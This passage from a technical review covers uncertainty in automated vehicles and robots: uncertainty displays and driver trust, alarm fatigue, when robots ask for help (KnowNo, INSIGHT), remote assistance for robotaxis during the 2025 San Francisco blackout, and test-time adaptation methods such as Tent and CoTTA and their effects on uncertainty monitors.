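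*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller et al., 2013) reports the opposite result for trust. Drivers worked on other tasks while a simulated car drove itself, with high reliability in some drives and low reliability in others. One group saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. These drivers trusted the system more than the group without the symbol did, even though they knew more about where it was fallible. They also had more time left before a collision when the automation failed.

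*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) contrasts the two results, noting that Beller's symbol was a simple humanlike figure, while Helldin's bars were abstract. The design may explain the difference, but so may the driving conditions, since the bars repeatedly showed drivers in heavy snow that the car was having trouble. Both displays improved drivers' response to a failure, which matters more for safety than whether trust rose or fell.

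Displays also take up drivers' attention. In *Automation Transparency* (2019), Kunze and colleagues showed drivers a stylised heartbeat with a number beside it. Drivers watched the road more when uncertainty was higher and took over more safely, but the display increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. A heartbeat or a bar also doesn't show why the car is uncertain. Researchers have tried to fix this by colouring the objects the car recognises on an augmented-reality windscreen. According to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments*, this improved drivers' awareness of the situation without changing their trust or mental workload.

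Most of these experiments last about an hour, and people may stop noticing by the third day a display that attracted their attention on the first. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues had 50 people watch real driving videos every morning and evening for three days in 2025. This design can separate a first impression from a more settled opinion. But people watching a video cannot take over, so it can't measure whether a display still helps them respond faster.

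Many questionnaires measure certainty on a single scale from uncertain to certain. *Dissociating certainty and uncertainty for passengers of autonomous vehicles* (2026) found that the two feelings are not exact opposites, so a display that makes passengers less uncertain may not make them more certain by the same amount. The paper recommends measuring each separately.

### Trust and false alarms

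Drivers' trust is well calibrated if they rely on the system more where it is more reliable. A display that lowers trust equally in sunshine and fog therefore does little to improve calibration, even if average trust looks suitably low. Researchers have to compare behaviour across conditions, for example by checking whether drivers look at the road more often as visibility falls.

Trust can also change during a single drive. In *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), drivers watched YouTube videos while a simulated car drove itself and sometimes failed. Eight times per drive, the experimenters asked them how much they trusted the system at that moment, on a scale from one to seven. A single questionnaire at the end could miss that trust fell sharply after a failure and recovered ten minutes later.

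Drivers who get repeated false alarms learn to delay their response or ignore the system, which is known as alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. When unfamiliar conditions are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), most participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true.

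If drivers behaved in the same way, a less sensitive monitor could protect more of them. Suppose one monitor detects 95% of dangerous drops in visibility, but only 20% of its alerts are correct. Drivers would respond to 20% of its alerts, so they would act in 19% of the dangerous cases. If another monitor detects only 70% of the dangerous drops but 60% of its alerts are correct, drivers would act in 42% of the cases. These figures are probably too pessimistic for both monitors, because real drivers can look up and check the road. But a car moving at 29 m/s travels another 29 m for each second the driver spends checking.

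NHTSA also spent four years investigating complaints that Teslas slowed down unexpectedly, as a car may do after a false alarm. It closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That decision is weak evidence about alarm fatigue, because a harmless false alarm can still make the driver slower to respond to a real one.

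Designers can reduce the problem by matching the signal to the strength of the evidence. A slight loss of visibility might change only the display. A larger loss might add a short sound and a reason, such as "fog ahead", while the car starts to slow down. The car can then reserve its loudest alarm for when the driver must act at once. Like the planner, this approach uses less disruptive responses first, so a mild warning that proves unnecessary interrupts the driver for only a second or two.

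### Passengers and pedestrians

Passengers in a driverless car have no controls to take over, so a display serves mainly to show them what the car has recognised. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty on Display* that screens in Waymo's cars and in Teslas running FSD distinguish a recognised dog, cat or deer from an object that appears only as an ambiguous white dot. A Tesla driver can also use the screen as a rough check on the software. If the driver can see a lorry through the windscreen but not on the screen, that is a clear warning. This check may fail in thick fog, when the driver and the software may both miss the lorry.

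Luo and colleagues tested whether a car could also communicate its uncertainty to pedestrians. In virtual reality, 26 people aged 18 to 34 crossed a street at night in front of an approaching driverless car. In some trials, a screen on the front of the car displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In others, the car signaled its confidence through uneven motion. For low confidence, it slowed from 11 m/s to 2 m/s, sped up to 7 m/s and then stopped.

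Participants found the percentages clearer and more intuitive, and felt safer with them. The motion was ambiguous, especially at low confidence, probably because a car that speeds up towards a pedestrian looks like it isn't going to stop.

The experiment is weaker evidence about safety. The percentages were invented, and the car stopped every time, so participants who ignored a warning of 20% were not harmed. In the trials with percentages, the car braked gently from 35 m away, which left about six seconds to read the screen. A higher percentage made people feel more positive about the car, which would be dangerous if the number were poorly calibrated. Pedestrians the car fails to detect most need a warning, but they would get no message.

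## Asking a person for help

Some machines can ask a person for help when they are uncertain. A household robot can ask its owner which cup to move, and a driverless taxi can ask a remote assistant whether it may pass a stopped lorry. The answer can resolve uncertainty that more sensor data would not, but it takes up the person's time and the machine has to wait for it.

### Acting, asking or stopping

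A machine that is unsure what to do can carry out its best guess, ask a person or stop. Suppose its best guess is wrong with probability p and a mistake costs C. A question costs q in the person's attention, plus w for each minute of an expected wait T. The person's answer is wrong with probability r, and stopping costs S. The expected costs are

acting: p × C

asking: q + w × T + r × C

stopping: S

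and the machine should choose the cheapest. Suppose a robot is about to put a bowl in a microwave and there is a 20% chance that it has picked the wrong one. Measured in minutes of its owner's time, a damaged microwave costs 60 and an unheated meal costs 10. Acting then costs 12. If a question takes one minute of attention, two minutes of waiting cost 0.5 each and the owner answers wrongly 1% of the time, asking costs 2.6, so the robot should ask. If the chance of a mistake were only 2%, acting would cost 1.2 and the question would not be worth asking. If the owner were out for an hour, asking would cost 31.6 and the robot should stop.

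Asking for help is also useless if the answer comes too late to matter. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of software agents built on large language models, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that the decision to step in should depend on whether doing so now would change the outcome, and that a high chance of failure is not enough reason by itself. In their own tests, on four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. A robot that relies on a language model therefore needs a better estimate of p than the model's stated confidence.

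### Asking when several actions remain

KnowNo, an early method for robots that plan with a language model, uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot told to place "the bowl" in a microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. The model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps every option above a threshold, which it sets from 400 example scenarios with known correct answers.

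If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.30 to the metal one, both options remain, so the robot asks the person to choose. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. A stricter limit on errors lowers the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks more often.

If the person always answers correctly, the plan can fail only when the right option is missing from the set, so the set's coverage is a guaranteed success rate for the plan. With 95% coverage at each step, ten independent steps would all succeed only about 60% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores each example task by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step, which makes the guarantee apply to the whole task.

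Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with Simple Set, which adds options from most to least probable until their total probability passes a chosen level, with no conformal correction. They tuned Simple Set to produce correct plans as often as KnowNo.

| Method | Food sorting: tasks completed | Steps with a question | Kitchen: tasks completed | Tasks with a question |
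|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 76% | 67% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 72% | 75% | 81% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Help nearly doubled the success rate in food sorting, but the robot asked at least one question in 92% of the trials, so a person had to be available almost every time. The researchers made many instructions ambiguous on purpose, so the robot probably asked for help more often than it would in ordinary use.

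In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were correct, slightly above the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the steps it chooses and that the model receives a correct description of the objects. It also assumes that new tasks resemble the 400 examples, so it may not hold in an unfamiliar kitchen, just as an error bound calibrated in clear weather may not hold in fog.

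In a test without the robot, Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with the weaker GPT-3.5. 
The plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. A calibrated system compensates for a worse model by asking more questions, which helps it complete tasks correctly but makes more work for the person answering.

### Learning when to ask

KnowNo needs a short list of actions to choose from. Vision-language-action models, a newer kind of robot policy, turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements, so they have no such list. Their errors often build up gradually, for example as a gripper drifts away from a carrot.

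*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trains a small separate network to predict when a robot's control policy needs help. The policy encodes each short burst of movement as a series of tokens. For each token, the network receives the entropy of the policy's prediction, the probability of the chosen token, and estimates of data and model uncertainty. It uses these to estimate whether the robot should ask for help before making the movement.

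The network learned from recorded runs of a robot arm in a toy kitchen. In one version, an expert marked every step at which the planned movement did not help to complete the task. A second version needed less labeling because it learned only from whether each run succeeded. Karli and colleagues compared both with a conformal threshold on entropy, set to miss no more than 20% of the steps that needed help. They used 160 runs in familiar arrangements and 469 with moved, turned or previously unseen objects.

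| Method | Familiar: precision | Recall | F1 | Shifted: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on marked steps | 80% | 78% | 78% | 73% | 43% | 53% |
| Trained on outcomes | 85% | 19% | 29% | 71% | 10% | 17% |
| Conformal threshold | 32% | 82% | 45% | 45% | 75% | 56% |

On familiar arrangements, the network trained on marked steps did much better than the conformal threshold. After the shift, it missed more than half of the steps that needed help. These figures and the reported accuracy imply that the share of steps needing help rose from about 27% to 43%, while the share at which the network triggered a request for help stayed at about a quarter.

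The conformal threshold had a slightly higher F1 score after the shift, but it flagged about 70% of all steps, and 45% of its requests for help were justified, which is hardly better than asking at random.

More varied training data may help. Karli and colleagues also tested the network on runs from a simulator with different tasks. Adding the shifted runs to its training data raised its F1 score for identifying failed runs from 51% to 75%, although the results varied widely between repeats.

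In failed runs, the network trained on marked steps first asked for help at step 5.6 on average, compared with step 7.9 for the network trained on outcomes. The network trained on marked steps also interrupted successful runs more often, 0.7 times per run compared with 0.1. These figures don't show how many tasks a person could have rescued when the network first asked.

### Questions that words cannot settle

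A person can clear up an ambiguous instruction in a few words, but a verbal answer is little help if the robot lacks the skill to do the task. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) separate these two cases in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their robot samples ten possible movements from its policy, and a world model predicts what the camera would show after each. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in text, merges duplicates, and judges which outcomes match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The robot keeps the set of options that pass a conformal threshold.

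| What remains in the set | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One predicted outcome | Carries out that movement |
| Several options | Asks the person what they meant |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks the person to guide the arm, then learns from the correction |

The vision-language model tended to be overconfident. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the person's "dominant-hand side" and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model strongly favours that hole and overlooks the possibility that the person is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it first list the possible intentions and give each a probability. The probability of an option y is then

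P(y) = Σ_θ P(y given θ) × P(θ given the instruction)

where θ is a possible intention. If the model gives a 30% chance that the person means the left-hand hole, "none of the above" gets about 30%, because none of the ten movements would reach it.

The team tested a real robot arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins. With ambiguous instructions, the original policy succeeded in 35% of trials. Choosing among its movements with an uncalibrated model raised this to 50%, asking questions raised it to 65%, and training on the human corrections raised it to 80%. Each stage had only 20 trials, so each 15-point gain is three more successes.

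People had to guide the arm during 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. Copies can disagree about how to grasp a cup even if every grasp would work, so disagreement leads to needless requests. The advantage over a watching person almost disappeared in a harder task, inserting a block into a hole (5% compared with 6%). However, that person also had to watch every run, which the percentages do not count.

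Yuan and colleagues assume that the world model predicts each outcome correctly and that the text describes it fully. If the world model shows a block sliding into a hole that the real arm would miss, the robot will act when it should ask for training.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

The robots in these experiments had a person nearby who was mostly free to help. In a driverless taxi fleet, thousands of cars share a small team of remote assistants. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their teams work.

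The car normally starts the exchange. Zoox's reply describes a tool that shows staff the car's planned action and lets them see and hear what its sensors pick up. Waymo's reply lists tasks ranging from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo's cars also request help as an extra check in some situations they could handle confidently alone. They keep working on the problem while they wait, and the company says they resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

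The car generally keeps control of its steering and brakes and can reject advice. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, says that its staff can only give information or suggestions and that a lorry follows them only when it finds a safe way to do so. There are exceptions at other companies. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, though as of February it had used the tool only in training. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' answers, says that Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

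According to the report, cars are unlikely to reject bad advice reliably. It cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. A car can check advice against its own sensors and refuse a path that a cyclist has just entered, but it will have much more trouble catching a wrong answer to a question it could not settle itself. The person's error rate, r in the cost comparison, therefore matters even if the car keeps control.

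Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way transmission delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. With the longer delay, a remote driver's command would arrive half a second after an event on the road, even if the driver reacted instantly. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 7.5 m in that time. The delay matters much less for advice to a car that can brake and steer by itself. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers the companies' delays a serious risk, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. An assistant also takes seconds to review a scene and answer, and a queue can add minutes.

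The companies say their vehicles can reach a safe stop without help if the connection fails. Waymo's cars look for a suitable place to pull over, and Aurora's lorries would make a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the motorway. This fallback handles a lost connection better than a slow answer from a person, because a car that is still connected may have reason to keep waiting where it is.

### When many cars ask at once

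Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars ask, which all seven companies refused to disclose. The average number of busy assistants is

requests per minute × minutes per request

Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes one minute. On average, that keeps about 17 people busy. If the requests come at random, independent times, the number busy at any moment usually stays within about eight of that average. According to a standard queueing formula, 25 people on duty could answer about 96% of requests immediately.

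If all 1,000 cars request help within the same ten minutes, answering them in that time would take 100 people. The team of 25 answers 250 requests and leaves 750 cars waiting. The last car waits half an hour, although the cars made no more requests than in an ordinary hour.

When cars run into problems independently, the share needing help at any moment varies less in a larger fleet, so the fleet needs fewer assistants per car. A fleet of 10,000 cars would keep about 167 assistants busy on average, and around 195 could handle most random peaks. That is fewer than 20 per thousand cars, compared with 25 for the smaller fleet.

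This advantage disappears when a change in conditions, such as smoke, snow or a power cut, affects many cars at once. Cars that run the same software tend to become unsure about the same things. If all 10,000 cars asked for help within ten minutes, answering them would occupy 1,000 people, the same number per car as in the smaller fleet.

Better software can make such a peak harder to handle. Waymo told Markey that its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves, and that it will adjust its staffing to match. A company that cuts its team in line with ordinary demand has fewer people on duty when a change affects many cars at once. Waiting cars can also create more work, because a taxi that blocks a junction creates a new problem for the cars behind it.

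### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo adopted these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

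Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | First reports of dark signals; no notable problems for the cars |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |

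Some cars stayed at dark junctions while they waited for an answer. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company classed as needing outside help. These stops add up to at least 53 hours. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as congestion, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

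The timing of the requests seems to have mattered more than their total number. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a one-minute request, and the requests had been spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension, they would have occupied about 20 people. Waymo has not published the number of requests or explained why they surged five hours after the first signals failed. Axios reported that the outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, but in its account Waymo blames the volume of requests and does not mention lost connections.

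City officials described more serious effects than Waymo did. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three of the cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had only 829 cars in the area, so that figure probably counts stops rather than cars.

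The telephone line for emergency workers, the people who most needed cars moved, became overloaded too. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is fair insofar as the cars requested help as their designers intended. But the rule for requesting help was part of the software, and it made the cars send people the same question about one junction after another.

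In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith argues that a system belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it awaits help. He wants the definition of that condition to include a minimum standard. Without one, a car that merely pauses in a junction might qualify, even though each extra minute there causes more disruption than the last as traffic builds up behind it. A car that received an estimate of the current wait for help could pull over before it reached the junction.

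Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as having a blackout, which reduces the number of requests from cars there. This should work because a signal that looks dark is much more likely to be dark during a blackout. Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and that a car fails to see a working light equally often. A signal that looks dark then has only about a 50% chance of being dark, so it is worth asking a person. If 90% of the signals in a district have lost power, the chance rises above 99.99% and asking is a waste of time. By marking the district, one person can replace thousands of separate answers.

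The mark helps only with blackouts. Waymo also has a new internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, which should let staff respond sooner, but smoke or an earthquake would prompt different requests. According to Zoox's reply to Markey, the company tracks how busy its assistants are, whatever the cause, and if necessary calls in more staff, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available to passengers.

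## Updating perception models during operation

A remote assistant can identify an object ahead of a car as an empty bag, but cannot improve the car's perception network so that it works better in fog. In the fog simulation described earlier, training on labelled foggy images recovered most of a detector's lost accuracy, but a car that has just driven into an unfamiliar fog bank has no labels. Test-time adaptation tries to recover some of that accuracy using only the unlabelled camera images.

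### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal features on a common scale. For a feature x, the layer computes

x′ = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and shift that the network learns in training. In ordinary use, μ and σ stay fixed at their training values, which can be badly wrong in new weather.

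Suppose a feature that responds to edges has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in clear air. A strong edge with a value of 18 is two standard deviations above the mean. Fog lowers the mean to 6, the standard deviation to 1, and the value of the same edge to 8. If the layer still uses the clear-air statistics, it places the edge half a standard deviation below the mean, so later layers treat it as a weak edge. If the layer re-estimates the mean and standard deviation from the foggy images, the edge is again two standard deviations above the mean.

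This correction needs neither labels nor training. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 artificial corruptions at five strengths. Averaged over all 75 conditions, new statistics raised a classifier's accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, from 73.5% to 85.6%. The gain was 25.9 points for random noise but only 4.6 points for weather effects, which had reduced accuracy less to begin with.

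The images used to estimate the statistics have to be a fair sample of the new conditions. According to Maharana and colleagues, these methods generally need batches of at least 64 images, which a camera takes 6.4 seconds to collect at ten frames a second. If the car follows one lorry for that time, the new statistics will reflect the lorry as well as the fog.

### Minimising entropy

Tent (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adds a training step to the new statistics. After each batch, it calculates the average entropy of the network's predictions, then adjusts γ and β to lower it. These values make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. The adjustment takes effect from the next batch.

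On corrupted photographs, confident predictions were right more often than uncertain ones, and heavier corruption raised the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Slightly adjusting the whole network to make its predictions more confident may therefore also reduce the errors that corruption causes. On ImageNet-C, a larger set of corrupted photographs, the error rate was 49.9% with new normalization statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent. The extra step added less in Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, where Tent's average gain was 13.3 points, 12.2 of which came from the new statistics alone.

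Nothing in the entropy formula depends on the correct answer. Suppose a network gives a shape in the fog a probability p = 0.6 of being a pedestrian and 0.4 of being a post. With two classes, the slope of the entropy is

dH/dp = log₂((1 − p) / p)

At p = 0.6 the slope is −0.58, so raising p lowers the entropy. Minimising entropy pushes probabilities above 0.5 towards one and those below 0.5 towards zero. The table shows the effect if the updates raise p to 0.9.

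| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "pedestrian" | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Entropy | 0.97 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Probability of the right answer, if it is a pedestrian | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the right answer, if it is a post | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If 60% of such shapes are pedestrians, the network was well calibrated before the update. After the update, it is 90% confident but still right only 60% of the time.

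Wang and colleagues recognised that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the top class. Tent therefore minimises entropy over a whole batch, using parameters that all the images share. This makes the trivial solution harder to reach, because a change that makes one prediction more confident may make another less confident. Even so, when Wang and colleagues applied a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent increased the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

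### The conflict with monitoring

A monitor that raises an alarm when entropy exceeds 0.8 bits would flag the shape in the fog before the update but not after it, so the planner would no longer get a warning even though the image is no clearer.

The effect may be worse for objects detected with low confidence. Many detectors give each possible object its own score between zero and one. If a barely visible pedestrian has a score of 0.3, minimising entropy pushes the score towards zero. A planner that would have slowed down for a 30% chance of a pedestrian might then no longer slow down.

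Updating the normalisation statistics can also hide a change from a monitor that measures distance from the training data. In the edge example, the adapted layer gives the same output in fog as in clear air, so a monitor that uses later features detects no change. That result is misleading unless the network has recovered. The monitor can track the statistics instead, because a fall in σ from 4 to 1 is strong evidence that the images have changed.

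A simple safeguard is for the monitor to use a frozen copy of the original model. Updates cannot degrade the copy's uncertainty estimates, but those estimates reflect how well the original model performs, not the adapted one. Running a second model also takes computing time. In addition, an error bound calibrated on the original model's errors may not hold for the adapted model.

Another option is to train the model on only some of the images. The EATA method skips images whose entropy is above a threshold, which Guha Majumdar and Saha set at 40% of the maximum. The shape with p = 0.6 has 97% of the maximum entropy for two classes, so EATA would skip it, but a confident mistake would pass this filter. EATA also skips images whose predictions resemble earlier ones. In these tests, its accuracy differed from that of new statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average. The filters seem to have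 removed most of the effect of entropy minimisation as well as its risks.

A few methods instead raise entropy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) gives the example of AUTO, which updates the model on samples it classifies as unknown. This could preserve the warning if the system can identify unknown inputs, which is the same difficult detection problem the monitor has to solve.

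### Averaged teachers and partial resets

Tent uses the network's current predictions as its only guide, so a mistake can reinforce itself. CoTTA, from Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, takes its guidance from a steadier copy of the network. It starts with two identical copies, a student and a teacher, and repeats four steps:

1. The teacher predicts the content of the new image. If the original model has low confidence in that image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered versions of it, for example flipped or rescaled ones.
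2. A training step moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's: new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student.
4. A small, random share of the student's weights return to their original values.

The teacher makes the final prediction. With a typical α of 0.999, a bad update to the student changes the teacher by only a thousandth as much. The resets limit how far the student can drift. If each weight had a 0.1% chance of being reset to its original value at each update, about 63% of the weights would be reset at least once in 1,000 updates.

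These protections allow CoTTA to update every weight in the network, but keeping two networks roughly doubles the memory needed, and averaging over altered images multiplies the teacher's computation. Lee, Jung and colleagues used 14 altered versions of each street image in *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025). *CRoP* (2024), a paper on personalising models that sense human activity, warns that the extra computation could make methods such as CoTTA too slow for real-time use.

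### Results in real bad weather

The usual driving test starts with a segmentation network trained on the clear-weather images of Cityscapes and adapts it to ACDC's real fog, night, rain and snow. For each class, the intersection over union (IoU) is

IoU = correct pixels / (predicted pixels + true pixels − correct pixels)

Suppose 1,000 pixels show people, and the network labels 800 pixels as people, 600 of them correctly. The IoU is 600 / (800 + 1,000 − 600), or 50%. The overall score, mean IoU, is the average over 19 classes. Each class counts equally, so poor results on people or poles lower the score as much as equally poor results on road, even though road covers a much larger area of each image.

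Maharana and colleagues collected results for a network called SegFormer, which went through the four conditions ten times without a reset.

| Mean IoU (%) | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.2 | 40.3 | 59.8 | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| Tent | 67.8 | 37.5 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| CoTTA | 71.5 | 42.8 | 62.5 | 60.2 | 59.3 |
| DAT (2024) | 73.5 | 44.8 | 65.2 | 62.8 | 61.6 |
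| Hybrid-TTA (2025) | 74.2 | 45.5 | 66.0 | 63.2 | 62.2 |

The best method gained 5.5 points on average. Night remained the worst condition for every method, and even after adaptation, the best network scored far lower at night than the unadapted one did in fog. Adaptation therefore helps in bad conditions, but a car still has to treat night as harder than fog or rain.

Tent made the network worse in all four conditions. Maharana and colleagues attribute this to SegFormer's layer normalisation, which calculates new statistics from every input. It stores no clear-weather statistics for Tent to correct, so Tent loses the part of its method that usually helps most.

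That explains why Tent did not help at first, but it doesn't fully explain the harm. Lee and colleagues report scores for each round of adaptation, including rounds on Cityscapes images with artificial brightness changes, fog, frost and snow. The table gives Tent's average score in the first and last rounds. DeepLabV3+ is an older network that does use batch normalisation.

| Network and images | No adaptation | Tent, first round | Tent, last round |
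|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer, ACDC (3 rounds) | 56.7 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| SegFormer, artificial weather (10 rounds) | 53.7 | 53.3 | 45.0 |
| DeepLabV3+, artificial weather (10 rounds) | 37.2 | 54.6 | 29.9 |

With DeepLabV3+, Tent gained 17 points in the first round but ended seven points below the unadapted network. With SegFormer, it started almost level with the unadapted network and then declined. The type of normalisation therefore affects the initial gain, but the later decline occurs with both types.

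Lee and colleagues' images show how such a decline might begin. In snow, the network confuses snow-covered roads with pavements, and under street lights it labels night sky as trees. Tent makes the network more confident in these labels, and the next update starts from the altered network.

### Decline over long runs

Researchers distinguish two reasons why a model that keeps updating can get worse over time. Error accumulation occurs when the model trains on its own wrong predictions and then makes more of them. Forgetting occurs when repeated updates overwrite what the model learned from labelled data, so that it may perform worse after fog clears than it did before the fog.

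Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, looked for declining accuracy by repeating standard test sequences 20 times. The table shows average accuracy on the strongest corruptions in CIFAR-10-C when models were updated on batches of 10 or 64 images.

| Method | Batches of 10 | Batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5% | 56.5% |
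| New statistics only | 75.1% | 79.1% |
| Tent | 39.0% | 20.1% |
| CoTTA | 23.8% | 56.0% |
| CoTTA with a frozen teacher | 69.7% | 68.3% |

Over these long runs, Tent and CoTTA both ended up performing worse than the unadapted model. Updating only the statistics worked best of the methods shown, probably because they are recomputed for each batch, so errors cannot carry forward.

Averaging the teacher's weights delays the decline but does not prevent it. With an α of 0.999, the original weights make up 0.999ⁿ of the teacher after n updates, which is 77% after 256 updates, 37% after 1,000 and less than 0.005% after 10,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including the errors they had learned. CoTTA also resets some of the student's weights to their original values, which then feed into the teacher, but this was not enough to prevent the decline in this test.

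Sójka and colleagues instead keep the teacher frozen at its original weights. The teacher still makes mistakes in new conditions, but they do not get worse as the student changes. Across four teacher-student methods, five benchmarks and two batch sizes, the original versions lost accuracy in 21 of 40 long tests. With a frozen teacher, the adapted model fell below the unadapted one in only three. But a frozen teacher also limits how much the student improves. On ImageNet-C, with batches of 64, CoTTA reached 52.8% accuracy with its usual teacher and only 35.4% with a frozen one, though both were well above the unadapted model's 18.0%.

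Guha Majumdar and Saha found no such decline. They ran Tent, EATA and a method that only recomputes statistics through 256 consecutive batches of six strong corruptions, without resets. When random noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy was 76.4%, up from 74.4%.

The two findings are compatible because the tests differ greatly in length. Twenty passes through CIFAR-10-C cover three million images, or about 46,900 updates with batches of 64, which is 183 times the 256 updates in the shorter test. The starting model does not explain the difference, since the unadapted networks in both studies scored 56.5% on the strongest corruptions. If a car updated its model ten times a second, 256 updates would take 26 seconds and 46,900 would take 78 minutes. The shorter test supports adapting while driving through a tunnel, but provides little evidence about adapting over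 a morning of driving. Guha Majumdar and Saha list longer streams as untested.

Adapting all the time can also lower accuracy. In their study, each method did worse than the unadapted model in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly slight fog or small changes in brightness or contrast, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, at 1.1 points for Tent with the slightest brightness change. A monitor could limit them by starting adaptation only after a substantial change and restoring the original model when conditions return to normal, as long as adaptation does not disable the monitor.

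### Using the car's own movement as a check

More confident perception does not necessarily produce a better plan. P²-TTA, a method for end-to-end driving models, therefore adds a signal from the car's movement. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, combine two losses:

total loss = perception entropy + λ × (predicted position − observed position)²

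To calculate the second part, P²-TTA runs the model with its current parameters on the previous camera frame, then compares where the resulting plan would put the car now with where the car actually is. If the plan would have put the car 5.0 m ahead and it has moved 4.6 m, the squared error is 0.16. The weight λ is one by default.

P²-TTA changes only the scales and shifts in selected normalisation layers. In UniAD, an end-to-end model that outputs detected objects as well as a driving plan, these are about 30,000 of 132 million parameters. P²-TTA limits each proposed update so that every parameter stays within 0.005 of its own recent average. It then accepts the update only if the earlier plan, recomputed with the new parameters, predicts the car's present position more accurately than it did with the old ones.

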